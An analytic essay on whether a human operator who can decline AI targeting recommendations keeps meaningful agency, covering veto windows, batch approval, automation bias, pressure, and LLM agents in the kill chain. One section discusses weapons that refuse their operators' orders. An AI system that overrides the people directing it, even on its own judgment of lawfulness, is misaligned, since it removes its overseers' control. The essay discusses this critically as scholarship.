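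In all three cases, Skerker and colleagues could value the fact that somebody able to understand what the driver's life was worth decided whether he would die. But this would have been equally true if all three operators had approved the strike, so on their account, refusal has no special value. Schwarz and Renic's remarks about vulnerability fit the first operator best, since she alone responded to the driver's situation.

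For Shany and Shereshevsky, it is enough that each operator could have done otherwise. They can agree that pity is more admirable than boredom, but all three operators had the same ability to choose. Of these accounts, only theirs places the value in being able to refuse, whatever the operator's reason.

### What remains without the motive

Heller's evidence about angry soldiers does not refute Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, because their argument does not require a moral motive. But a soldier who murders a prisoner has also made a choice and could have done otherwise. If choice is valuable whatever the motive, this choice had some value too, and Shany and Shereshevsky have to say that the harm outweighs it. Heller's evidence then becomes relevant again, because it shows some of the harm that must be weighed against the value of human control.

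The harm that a person's emotions can cause depends on what the person is able to do. A soldier with a rifle can shoot people whom a machine would not have targeted, but an operator who can only approve or decline recommendations cannot. If the software recommends 40 targets, a merciful operator might approve 30 and an operator full of hatred will approve all 40, but neither can add another. Compared with the same software attacking everything it recommends, the operator's emotions can only reduce the number of attacks. Heller's balance of mercy against cruelty therefore does not apply to this operator, unless anger also leads her to demand more targets or to loosen the software's criteria.

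Refusals can still do harm. The driver who is spared may deliver shells that kill the operator's own comrades, as the sergeant at Anzio would have pointed out. An operator can also show prejudice by sparing only the people who remind him of his family, whereas refusing on a whim at least favours no one. These harms arise whether or not anyone asks about motives.

It is harder to justify accepting these drawbacks to protect a whim. Voting offers a partial answer. Election officials count a ballot cast on a whim like any other, without asking for the voter's reasons. Inspecting motives would be intrusive and open to abuse, and it would deter people with good reasons. The same applies to the operator. If she had to prove that she felt pity, a commander could reject her proof. This is a good case for letting people decline without giving a reason.

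The option to refuse may not be worth having if nobody could ever use it for a good reason. Similarly, people value the vote largely because voters are able to judge, and few would campaign to extend it to creatures that could only mark ballots at random. An operator who refuses on a whim should still have the option, because other operators need it to refuse for good reasons and this one might need it for the same purpose tomorrow. Shany and Shereshevsky can keep their rule that any motive will do, but they need something like Skerker and colleagues' capacity for moral reasons to explain why the rule is worth keeping despite its drawbacks.

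Adding that capacity changes what an operator must be able to see. She can refuse on a whim with only a button, but to refuse out of pity she needs something to respond to, such as the sight of a man struggling with a jack. Heller remarks that people on a drone operator's screen appear as little more than moving smudges, and that compassion is irrelevant to a bombardier at 25,000 feet. Skerker and colleagues don't require the operator to see a face. A missile officer on a submarine meets their standard because he can know that his targets are human beings whose lives matter to them as his does to him. An operator whose display gives only a grid reference and a confidence score can still refuse on a whim, but she may not know whether anyone is there.

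## Does a person who can decline a recommendation keep the agency that an autonomous weapon removes?

Shany and Shereshevsky think an operator who can decline a recommendation keeps the agency that an autonomous weapon removes, even if the operator nearly always follows the software's recommendations. They see two differences between a decision support system and an autonomous weapon. The more important one, in their view, is what the operator defers to the machine about. The other is that an operator under pressure to follow a recommendation still has the formal ability to reject it.

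### Deferring on the law

Shany and Shereshevsky imagine software that gives a commander the exact location of a weapons cache in a residential building and reports as certain that no civilians are there. In heavy fighting, the commander will probably not question the report. Shany and Shereshevsky doubt that people defer to software as much as critics fear, and note that commanders may also rely too much on human intelligence officers. For the sake of argument, though, they assume the critics are right.

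Shany and Shereshevsky then suppose that people defer because they believe the software is better than they are at judging whether a target is lawful. A commander who accepts its assessment still has to decide whether to attack, since the law permits the attack without requiring it. Similarly, someone who trusts her lawyer's advice that she may sue a neighbour has not yet decided to sue. Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that deferring is itself a choice, so it need not conflict with human agency.

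Shany and Shereshevsky conclude only that one objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to decision support systems. They assume that the software applies the law at least as well as people do, and they set aside whether it is accurate and whether operators can check it, although they say the legality of these systems mostly depends on those questions. If the software has missed a family in the building, the commander's freedom to show mercy does not help them, because she does not know they are there. In a shorter piece, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they add that even constrained choices, which might fall short of meaningful human control as emerging international standards define it, could satisfy their concern about dignity.

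Besides dignity, Shany and Shereshevsky's case against autonomous weapons appeals to the restraint people show when they leave some lawful targets alone. Unlike their argument about choice, which can hold even if operators always defer to the software, the argument about restraint depends on operators actually refusing some recommendations. If software finds 200 lawful targets in a month, an operator who always defers will approve 200 attacks, as many as an autonomous weapon would carry out. They acknowledge in a footnote that software of this kind could multiply targets and escalate the suffering.

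### When the software recommends the attack

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision support systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. "This building stores ammunition" is a description, and an operator who believes it can still leave the building alone. "Strike this building tonight" is a recommendation, which already includes an answer to the question that Shany and Shereshevsky want to reserve for a person.

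Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. They warn of framing effects, in which the presentation of options influences the choice, and of action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Suppose the software offers a commander three ways of destroying the warehouse, by aircraft, artillery or drone, and ranks them by cost. She can reject all three, but leaving the warehouse alone is not on the list. If she defers to the software now, she defers on whether to attack as well as on the law. Adding "no strike" to the list would help, although the software could still rank it last.

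Shany and Shereshevsky can still use their other argument, that deferring is itself a choice. Suppose an operator checks a hundred recommendations on Monday, concludes that the software is reliable and approves everything from then on. On Thursday it recommends an attack on the driver changing his wheel. Her decision on Monday was about recommendations in general, much as the officer who activated a weapon at noon decided about people with rifles in general. But the operator has to press a button again on Thursday, so unlike the officer, she has a chance to change her mind.

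The argument is less convincing for an operator who never decided to trust the software but drifted into approving its recommendations. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which described an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes. The delegation argued that someone can control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement. It is hard to call a reflex a choice, so Shany and Shereshevsky would have to say that the operator's agency lies in being able to stop approving.

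Operators may also stop feeling that the decision is theirs. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, warns that leaders may treat the machine's output as "moral insulation" and experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. Someone in that state can still refuse, but poorly fits Raz's idea of a person who is part author of his own life.

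### What an AI agent leaves for the person to decide

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) is the most direct challenge to relying on a final human decision. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic writes about agents built on large language models. These agents plan their own steps, use other software and sensors, and check the results. A commander could tell such an agent in plain English that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent could redirect a drone, weigh conflicting reports, and recommend a target and a weapon to use against it.

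Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with this. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the department's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for technology that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Older systems consult a person at points their designers fixed in advance. An AI agent can decide for itself whether to ask for human input or collect more data and carry on. It also breaks a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. Davidovic concludes that these agents take over initiative and interpretation, so human judgement has little effect in the parts of the kill chain where they work.

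Davidovic considers the objection that a person still makes the final decision about each target. She answers that human judgement must at least form part of the explanation of why a strike happened. She compares the person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's report. The officer reports that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic calls a final sign-off in such cases "little more than window-dressing".

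The comparison explains well who caused the mistake. It is less effective against Shany and Shereshevsky, because a prosecutor with an incomplete file can still drop the case, and her decision would then be the main reason the man went free. By Davidovic's test, the same person may contribute little to the outcome when she approves and a great deal when she refuses. This helps Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, since they care mostly about refusals.

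A different omission would be a bigger problem for Shany and Shereshevsky. Software that filters reports for military relevance would probably include that a man was running along a parapet with a message but leave out that he was holding up his trousers. Everything in the report could be accurate and the target could be lawful, as they assume, but the operator would not see the detail that helped stop Orwell from shooting.

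Replacing human analysts with an AI agent removes people who could have refused earlier in the targeting process. Commanders have always worked from files that other people prepared, and human analysts leave things out too, but an analyst who discovers that the trucks carry flour can object. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency in targeting as distributed over many places and networked systems. The person who makes the final decision may have the same options as before, even though there are fewer chances for someone to refuse earlier in the process.

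### Four designs for the final decision

The value of being able to refuse also depends on how the system presents the decision to the operator. Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out five levels of control. At the highest, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target that a person must approve. At the fourth, it selects a target that a person has limited time to veto. At the lowest, it attacks without human involvement.

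An operator who must approve each target keeps the option to refuse, and can spare someone by pressing "decline" or by doing nothing. Sharkey rejects this design because he thinks it encourages automation bias. He is worried about the quality of approvals, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky ask only whether the operator could have withheld approval. Sharkey thinks a list of targets could be acceptable if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate about each one, but he warns that people may simply accept whatever the program ranks first.

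An operator who has a limited time to veto an attack is "on the loop." Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) leave out the time limit when they adapt Sharkey's levels, but it determines how much control the veto gives her. An operator with an hour can study the target and reconsider, whereas one with three seconds can spare everybody, or a few people at random, but cannot spare a man because of something she has noticed about him. Sharkey attributes some errors to the demand for a fast veto, and gives the example of the American Patriot system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

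Leveringhaus concedes that an operator's ability to override a weapon of this kind may be "vanishingly small". He accepts that autonomous weapons would then be less distinctive, and concludes that many established weapons are more troubling than people think. He apparently believes that the ability to do otherwise can become so small that it hardly matters. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that having a person on the loop is enough for meaningful human control, but they do not say how much time that person must have to intervene.

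A short veto window differs from pressure because the design removes the operator's ability to refuse once the window closes. If a commander shouts at an operator to hurry, refusing is harder, but the "decline" button still works a minute later.

Several veto windows may also be open at once. Suppose a new target appears every two seconds, each veto window lasts ten seconds, and the operator needs four seconds to consider a target. She could veto any one of the 30 targets that appear each minute, but she has time to consider only 15, so attacks on the other 15 will go ahead without anyone having thought about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that automation bias and compressed decision windows turn supervision on the loop into rubber-stamping.

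Batch approval may or may not let the operator remove individual names. If it does, she can spare anyone on a list of 40 targets, although with 20 minutes for the whole list she has only 30 seconds for each. If she must accept or reject the list as a whole, she can spare one messenger only by giving up the other 39 attacks. She can still refuse, but she can no longer decide about the messenger separately, which was supposed to distinguish her from the officer who sends an autonomous weapon.

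The distinction shrinks further if she approves a rule, such as "everything above 90 per cent confidence", without looking at the entries. In Leveringhaus's terms, she makes the macro-choice and leaves the micro-choices to the software. If the attacks take place hours after she approves the list, she also needs a way to recall them in case she changes her mind. Blanchard and Bruun say the line between autonomous weapons and decision support systems can blur in practice. Batch approval is a good example, because an army could call its software decision support even though nobody decides about any particular person.

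In the remaining design, the operator sees only a finished target profile, perhaps a location, a category and a confidence score. She can take as long as she likes, and nothing happens until she approves. Her option to refuse is as secure as when she approves targets one at a time with full information, but she may not know what she is refusing.

### What the operator needs to know

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), argues that an operator in this position cannot properly judge the target. For example, deciding whether a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities requires interpreting what that person is doing at the time. The operator does this herself if the system only displays the information it has gathered, but a system that turns the data into a profile ready for attack removes the context that gives the data meaning, and her approval becomes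 a "nominal input".

Part of Villar's argument is out of date. She writes that algorithms do not infer contextual information, but armies want the agents that Davidovic describes largely because those agents can. This weakens Villar's explanation but not her complaint about the operator, who is no better informed when a more capable machine interprets the context. An operator who is given a profile can still recover some of that context if she can open the underlying images, see which of the software's conclusions were uncertain and ask for another look.

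Villar mainly asks whether the operator can assess the lawfulness of an attack. Shany and Shereshevsky set that question aside by assuming that the software judges lawfulness correctly. Her argument is still relevant to their view, because an operator may also need context to decide whether to show mercy.

Lack of information and pressure are separate problems that need different remedies. One operator may have a clear video of the driver but a commander who punishes refusals. Another may have a considerate commander but a screen that shows only a grid reference. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who has both problems. He must answer for recommendations from a system that he neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit, and he has ninety seconds to decide. Ten more minutes would not let him audit the system, and he could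 make little use of full access to its workings in ninety seconds.

Even the formal ability to refuse a strike requires knowing that somebody is asking for approval. Suppose a worker labels photographs as "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" without knowing that the first label triggers an attack. She clicks "not a vehicle" and a driver survives. Her click stopped the attack, and she could have clicked otherwise, but she did not refuse to kill anyone because she did not know she was being asked to.

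The operator with the grid reference knows that she is being asked to authorise violence, and she can refuse. But if she doesn't know whether the coordinates belong to a man or an empty fuel tank, she has not decided to let a man live. Her refusal expresses only her attitude to the strike. This may be enough for the part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that concerns the attacker, since she has departed from the script of the war. For the part that concerns the target, her refusal is no better than a lottery, because it isn't based on who or what would be hit.

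How much information the law or an army should require therefore depends on what the option to refuse is for. An operator who objects to killing in general needs to know only that a strike may kill people. To spare a particular person, she needs to see something of that person, as Orwell did. Sharkey asks for much more, including that the operator be fully aware of the target area when the attack begins, be able to notice changes, be mentally engaged, have time to deliberate and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about choice strictly requires only the means of stopping the attack and enough knowledge and time to use it.

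### Weapons that refuse their operators

A weapon might also decline an attack that a person has ordered. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, describes systems that reject an instruction to keep to a higher goal. Such a weapon would not carry out a commander's order to destroy a target if it detected many civilians nearby. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which suggests that weapons able to do so would be less objectionable. *Should Robots Refuse?* (2021) extends the discussion to orders to launch nuclear weapons.

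Holland Michel argues that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. When a weapon blocks a commander's unlawful order, the commander has not broken the law, but has not complied with it either, having tried to break it. In his view, the commander has done "some third thing", and the commander's agency as someone who can obey or disobey the law is compromised.

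The operator of a decision support system can stop an attack that the software proposes but may be unable to start one that it has not proposed. The operator of a weapon that can refuse orders can order an attack but cannot ensure that it happens. She can still decline to attack, because the weapon never compels her to, but she has lost part of her option to attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky should be able to accept this loss, because a weapon that blocks only unlawful attacks leaves its operator free to attack or spare any lawful target, which is the freedom they want to protect. If the weapon blocked every attack, its operator could still decline a recommendation, but declining would make no difference. The option to decline therefore gives her a choice only when she could also attack.

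Holland Michel's worry also seems to apply to fewer people than he suggests. A driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit still obeys the law if she never tries to exceed it. Only a driver who tries to speed is kept within the limit by the car rather than by her own choice, and most people will think that an acceptable tradeoff. The loss of control is more serious if a weapon mistakenly blocks an operator from firing on attackers, because she cannot overrule it and her comrades may die.

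A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders also cannot replace a person who can refrain from lawful attacks. A weapon that checked its orders only against the law would have fired at the man holding up his trousers if Orwell had ordered it to.

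## How does freedom from pressure differ from the ability to refuse?

Shany and Shereshevsky base their second distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons on "the formal ability to choose" and leave aside how free the choice is from outside influence. They accept that soldiers come under heavy social and psychological pressure, sometimes from comrades who want them to break the law, and that a decision in the chaos of battle may involve little independent thought. They still credit soldiers with agency, partly because criminal law holds soldiers responsible. They likewise credit agency to an operator who feels compelled to follow the software, and add that the people she might attack "do not lose all hope" that she will spare them.

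The epigraph of their article, from Dostoevsky, sets a higher standard. He writes that what man wants is "simply independent choice", whatever he must give up for it. A person can have a choice that isn't independent, and even someone who feels independent may have no choice.

### The clerk and the locked room

A manager tells a clerk to sign a false invoice or lose her job. She has two children and no savings, so the pressure is severe, but she can still refuse. The manager threatens her because she might refuse, and he would have no reason to if she couldn't.

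A person can also be free from pressure but unable to refuse. John Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, defines liberty as the power to do something or hold back from it, whichever the mind prefers. He imagines that people carry a sleeping man into a room and lock him in with somebody he has longed to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily, even though he is not free to leave.

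Two operators at neighbouring consoles could differ in both the pressure they face and their ability to refuse. The first has a considerate commander and a quiet shift, but her "decline" button is disconnected. She doesn't know this, and she would have approved all of the day's targets anyway. The second has a commander who shouts at anyone who declines, but her button works. By Shany and Shereshevsky's test, only the second operator has kept her agency. A test based on the absence of pressure would give the opposite result. Repairing the button would restore the first operator's ability to refuse but would not reduce the pressure on the second.

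Locke's definition mostly supports Shany and Shereshevsky. If the second operator preferred to decline, the strike would stop, so she has the power that Locke calls liberty. But this part of his definition does not cover where her preference came from, which is the starting point for the more demanding accounts of agency.

### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

Some philosophers doubt that having an alternative matters as much as Shany and Shereshevsky think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes the traditional view that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in 1969.

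In one of his cases, Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He would have given in to the threat, but he acts for his original reasons and the threat plays no part. Most people would hold him responsible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that the case suggests a threat excuses people only if they act because of it. The same notes also raise the objection that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty.

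Frankfurt therefore described a case without one, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* sets out in detail. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but prefers to keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible, although Black would have prevented any other outcome.

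*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply that Black must rely on an early sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign and didn't, so he still had a slight alternative, a "flicker of freedom".

Suppose that a commander has secretly installed a device that launches every recommended strike, whichever button the operator presses. The operator looks carefully at an enemy driver, decides that he should die and presses "approve". Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that she is responsible for her decision, just as she would have been without the device. But the driver would have died even if she had hesitated or pressed "decline".

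The argument about alternatives therefore threatens what Shany and Shereshevsky say about the attacker more than what they say about the target. If agency is whatever makes people responsible for their acts, it may not require an alternative, and holding soldiers responsible does not prove that they had one. But if the point of human control is that somebody might spare the driver, a device that rules this out defeats that point, however thoughtfully the operator decided.

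Frankfurt's case also draws attention to what actually led the person to act. His followers want to know how the operator came to press one button, not only whether she could have pressed the other.

### Formal and effective freedom

Philosophers often distinguish formal freedom, the absence of rules or barriers that stop a person from doing something, from effective freedom, which also requires the means to do it. A man in Lisbon who can't afford a ticket to Tokyo lacks the effective freedom to fly there, even though no law prevents him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some conceptions of freedom include having enough resources and power to make one's desires effective.

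An operator who wants to refuse also needs resources, including time to examine the target and a career that can survive the refusal. Suppose a headquarters lets its operators decline any recommendation but requires a written report and an interview for each refusal, which together take 40 minutes. An operator on an eight-hour shift receives 200 recommendations. She can decline any one of them, but 12 refusals would fill her shift and leave no time for the other 188. Someone who checked her authority over each target separately would miss this limit, because no rule forbids a thirteenth refusal.

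A person can have effective freedom without being free from pressure. The Stanford entry distinguishes freedom, the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and her own. An operator might have plenty of time, a secure job and no reports to write, yet approve every recommendation because she has absorbed her unit's belief that only cowards decline. She could refuse if she wanted to, but her unit has influenced what she wants.

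Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a similar problem in choices about careers and other life plans. People may have many options and not feel forced, while a system that ranks and recommends those options weakens their ability to examine them. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting (confronting a momentous choice as one's own), converting (being coerced into a new outlook) and drifting (getting there through inertia). Drifting is a good word for what happens to an operator who stops considering refusal without being told to, though approving a strike differs from choosing a profession because the operator is deciding about somebody else's life.

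### Raz's condition of independence

Shany and Shereshevsky borrow the idea of being part author of one's own life from Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives three conditions for such a life: certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. He adds that manipulation can invade people's autonomy without changing their options, because it distorts how they reach decisions.

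Raz, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite for the value of choice, therefore requires more than they do. They might answer that Raz is writing about a whole life, whereas they are writing about a single decision. A person can be the author of her life in general and still spend one night doing what a bully tells her. They can also point to Raz's qualification that people control their destiny only "to some degree". These are fair replies, and they can borrow one idea from Raz without accepting the rest. But the idea of authorship is much less appealing without the condition of independence. We wouldn't normally call a confession written at gunpoint the writer's own, even though she could have refused to write it.

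Raz's independence condition covers only the pressures that other people put on an operator. A commander who threatens her violates her independence, but a busy night does not, unless somebody deliberately overloads her to stop her from thinking. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his account is deeply relational for reasons of this kind. It also argues that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good. Shany and Shereshevsky should welcome that objection, because on their view a choice made on a whim still counts.

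### Relationships and self-trust

Theories of relational autonomy hold that people's autonomy depends on their relationships with others. On the weaker version, relationships cause people to gain or lose the abilities that autonomy requires. On the stronger version, having the right relationships is part of being autonomous.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) combine both kinds of requirement in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*. Autonomous people must be competent, have values that are authentically theirs, and live in social conditions that support them in acting on those values. They developed this account to evaluate software that makes decisions about people, such as a system Washington's public schools used to decide which teachers to dismiss. The account applies just as well to the person operating the software.

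An operator might spend a year hearing from her instructors that the software identifies targets better than she does, while her colleagues laugh whenever she hesitates. Nobody threatens or hurries her, but she no longer trusts her own judgment. Shany and Shereshevsky would say she keeps her agency because she can press "decline", whereas a relational theorist would say the people around her have taken away much of what she needs to press it.

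The stronger version makes good relationships a necessary condition of autonomy, which is awkward if a colleague with the same training ignores the laughter and keeps declining targets. She seems the most autonomous of the group, but her relationships are as bad as everyone else's, so the stronger version implies that she is not autonomous at all. The weaker version avoids this because it can treat her as someone whose training did not damage her.

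In *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, Holroyd raises a further objection to the stronger version. One main use of the concept of autonomy is to identify people whose choices others may not override for their own good. Holroyd argues that no theory can do this if it makes a social condition necessary for autonomy. If bad relationships deprive people of autonomy, dominated people also lose their protection against interference.

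Something similar could happen in a headquarters, although a superior who overrules an operator is rarely thinking of her own good. He might argue that he can ignore her refusal because she had been listening to a friend who opposes the war, so the refusal was not autonomous. The risk of such arguments is a good reason to honour every refusal without examining how freely the operator made it. It does not follow that her approvals should also go unexamined, because if pressure produced an approval, somebody dies whom she might have spared under better conditions.

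### Responding to reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which has two conditions (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*).

The person must be responsive to reasons, meaning she can recognise relevant reasons and act on them. The way she reaches her decision must also be her own. Drugs, brainwashing or manipulation can undermine this ownership.

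Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into conditions for a whole system, including the machine, its users and the institutions around them. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "Tracing" requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it. To meet this second condition, an army that names a lieutenant as responsible must also train her suitably and give her technology that lets her act on that responsibility.

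Fischer and Ravizza designed their theory to handle Frankfurt's case. In their theory, Jones is responsible because he decided in his own way and was able to respond to reasons, even though Black had closed off the alternative. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account of control on this theory, so they ask how well the system responds to reasons. For them, an open option at the last moment is at most one way of making the system responsive. Shany and Shereshevsky, by contrast, require an open option and don't ask how the operator decides.

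An army could satisfy either account while failing the other. Suppose a weapon held its fire whenever a thoughtful person would have, and its commander understood it and accepted responsibility for it, but nobody could stop it once it had selected a target. It might meet the conditions of tracking and tracing, but Shany and Shereshevsky would object that nobody could stop it. They would have no such objection to an operator who could refuse recommendations but approved every one without looking, even though her decisions would not respond to reasons.

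Kozlovski's own contribution helps Shany and Shereshevsky here. He points out that reasons don't always favour a single course of action, even after someone has weighed them all. A lawful attack on an army driver changing a wheel may be such a case, because there are reasons to destroy the truck and reasons to let the man live, but no common scale for comparing them. A system that tracks reasons perfectly still has to either attack or not. If people value having a person make that choice, a weapon that responds well to reasons cannot fully replace an operator with an open option. However, pressure would matter a great deal in these cases, because even a slight fear of the commander could settle a decision that the reasons leave open.

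### Agency that comes in degrees

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode defines agency in terms of making choices with the capacity to reason, and of an ability to act that society and culture help to form. In her account, when people work with AI, agency arises from their interaction with it, and how much of it the person has depends on working practices. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful".

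Two units might use the same software under the same rules, but operators in one open the images, question each other and sometimes send a recommendation back, while those in the other click through the list. Bode would place the two units at different points on her spectrum, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky's formal test would give the same result for both. The spectrum is more realistic but less useful to someone who has to set a minimum, because it has no unit of measurement and no point below which there is too little agency.

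Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, is more pessimistic. She also draws on Fischer and Ravizza, and concludes that moral agents must be free from "duress or undue influence" and able to foresee what their decisions may lead to. She doubts that people who work with AI-enabled weapons can meet these conditions, because the machine's workings are opaque, it operates too fast, and its predictions create a sense of urgency that pushes people to act rather than deliberate.

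Schwarz's article cites a strong objection to relying on the mere ability to refuse. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that being able to change a machine's course is not enough, because we may lack the information that would make us consider doing so. Schwarz compares a recommendation from software with one from a human commander. If the commander tends to see people with darker skin as threats, the operator may know this and challenge his order, but she may have no way of knowing that the software has the same bias.

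Schwarz also worries that the moral capacities of people who leave moral decisions to machines may "atrophy" over time. After five hundred days, an operator still has the "decline" button she had on her first, but she may no longer think of pressing it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects evidence that auditors and doctors lose skill or confidence when they rely on software. That makes Schwarz's fear plausible, although feeling pity for a stranger isn't much like auditing accounts, and the capacity for pity could survive even if auditing skill declined.

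### Commanders, comrades and queues

Threats and hierarchy make an operator less likely to refuse by making refusal riskier. A commander doesn't need to mention punishment if operators know he writes their promotion reports. An operator who fears him may see the target clearly and want to refuse the machine's recommendation, but approve it anyway.

An operator's peers often have no formal power over her, but she has to spend her days with them. She may also believe that refusing will leave them with more work or put them in danger. This makes peer pressure hard to separate from good reasons not to refuse. If sparing an enemy gun crew really would expose her comrades to shelling, their appeal to her loyalty gives her information she should consider. The pressure is improper if they make her ashamed of having considered anything else. Peers can also make refusing easier, as when a respected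 colleague declines a target first.

Operators can be overworked and rushed even when nobody bears them ill will. A commander who respects every refusal may still have too few operators, and the one on duty may have no attention left to consider mercy. Another operator or a shorter queue would help her more than courage would.

Automation bias is the hardest to classify because the operator may not feel any pressure. The clerk with the false invoice wants to refuse but feels pressured by the threat. An operator with automation bias may believe the recommendation and approve it with a clear conscience.

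The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but it leaves open whether all such influence is manipulation. Automation bias is influence of this kind, since the operator accepts the software's conclusion without being threatened and without weighing the reasons for it. Calling this manipulation would be odd if nobody intended it, but less odd if a designer had made the "approve" button large and green because they had noticed that operators then approve more targets.

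Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy can cover the unintended cases. According to *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account requires that people be able to reflect critically without being obstructed by manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning or internal obstacles. *Autonomy, ethical* adds that anyone who holds such a view must specify what counts as an obstruction. Automation bias seems a reasonable candidate, since it stops people from reflecting when they have reason to.

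Buijsman and colleagues help explain why the operator feels no conflict. Skilled people rely on doubt to know when to stop and check. A radiologist who sees that a patient moved during a scan, for example, knows that the image will be unreliable. AI systems usually give no such warning when they fail, and may give wrong answers with high confidence. The operator therefore never feels doubt, and we can infer little from her calm about how well she is deciding.

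Automation bias therefore seems to reduce the freedom of a choice without being pressure in the ordinary sense. The two problems need different remedies. A rule against punishing refusals protects an operator who wants to refuse but is afraid, but it doesn't help one who never thinks of refusing. She needs something that makes her doubt the recommendation, such as a display of how uncertain the software's outputs are. The two problems can also reinforce each other because, as Bode notes, automation bias grows in stressful situations. If a commander shouts at his operators to hurry, they may start accepting recommendations without being pressured.

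However, not all deference is bias. If an operator has good evidence that the software identifies trucks better than she does, she is right to trust it to identify them. Her trust becomes bias only if she stops checking even when she has reason to check.

### Two hundred recommendations

An invented example illustrates how pressure can make refusal much less likely without removing the option to refuse. Two operators each receive 200 recommendations, all lawful and each concerning one enemy soldier. Both can decline any recommendation by pressing a button. The unhurried operator has a 5 per cent chance of declining each one. The pressured operator has a commander who resents refusals and a queue that never shortens, and her chance is 0.1 per cent. For simplicity, each decision is independent of the others.

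The unhurried operator spares 10 people on average (200 × 0.05) and is almost certain to spare at least one. The pressed operator spares 0.2 people on average (200 × 0.001) and has about an 18 per cent chance of sparing anyone (1 − 0.999^200). An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would spare nobody. Measured by average lives spared, the pressed operator is only 2 per cent of the way from the autonomous weapon to the unhurried operator.

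By the formal test, the two operators have the same agency. This is a serious problem for Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about restraint, which depends on people actually leaving some lawful targets alone. The operator under pressure shows little more of that restraint than an autonomous weapon would.

The argument about hope is more complicated. Unlike someone facing that weapon, a soldier facing the pressured operator can believe he may survive, because he has one chance in a thousand. A patient with the same chance of recovery can still hope, and a doctor who took that chance away would do something worse than lower the odds by one in a thousand. Shany and Shereshevsky can therefore say that the step from no chance to some chance is especially important.

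But the patient would also care a lot about a treatment that raised the chance to one in twenty. It would be strange to tell him that the two treatments were equally good because both left room for hope. The soldier would likewise care which operator he faced, because his chance of survival is 50 times higher with the unhurried one.

The odds of being spared matter even if hope depends on facing a person, so Shany and Shereshevsky cannot dismiss them on that ground either. The example of the weapon that spares people at random showed that an operator's presence gives a soldier more than the same odds from a machine only if she might respond to him. It must then matter how likely she is to respond, and the pressed operator's commander has made that very unlikely. A soldier who knew about the commander would have good reason to despair, even though the operator's button worked.

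Someone who values hope can therefore give special weight to the option to refuse, but can't ignore pressure. Shany and Shereshevsky come close to admitting this when they conclude that decision support systems allow for "some degree of human agency and choice". If agency comes in degrees, an army can reduce it by putting pressure on operators, even if they can still refuse.

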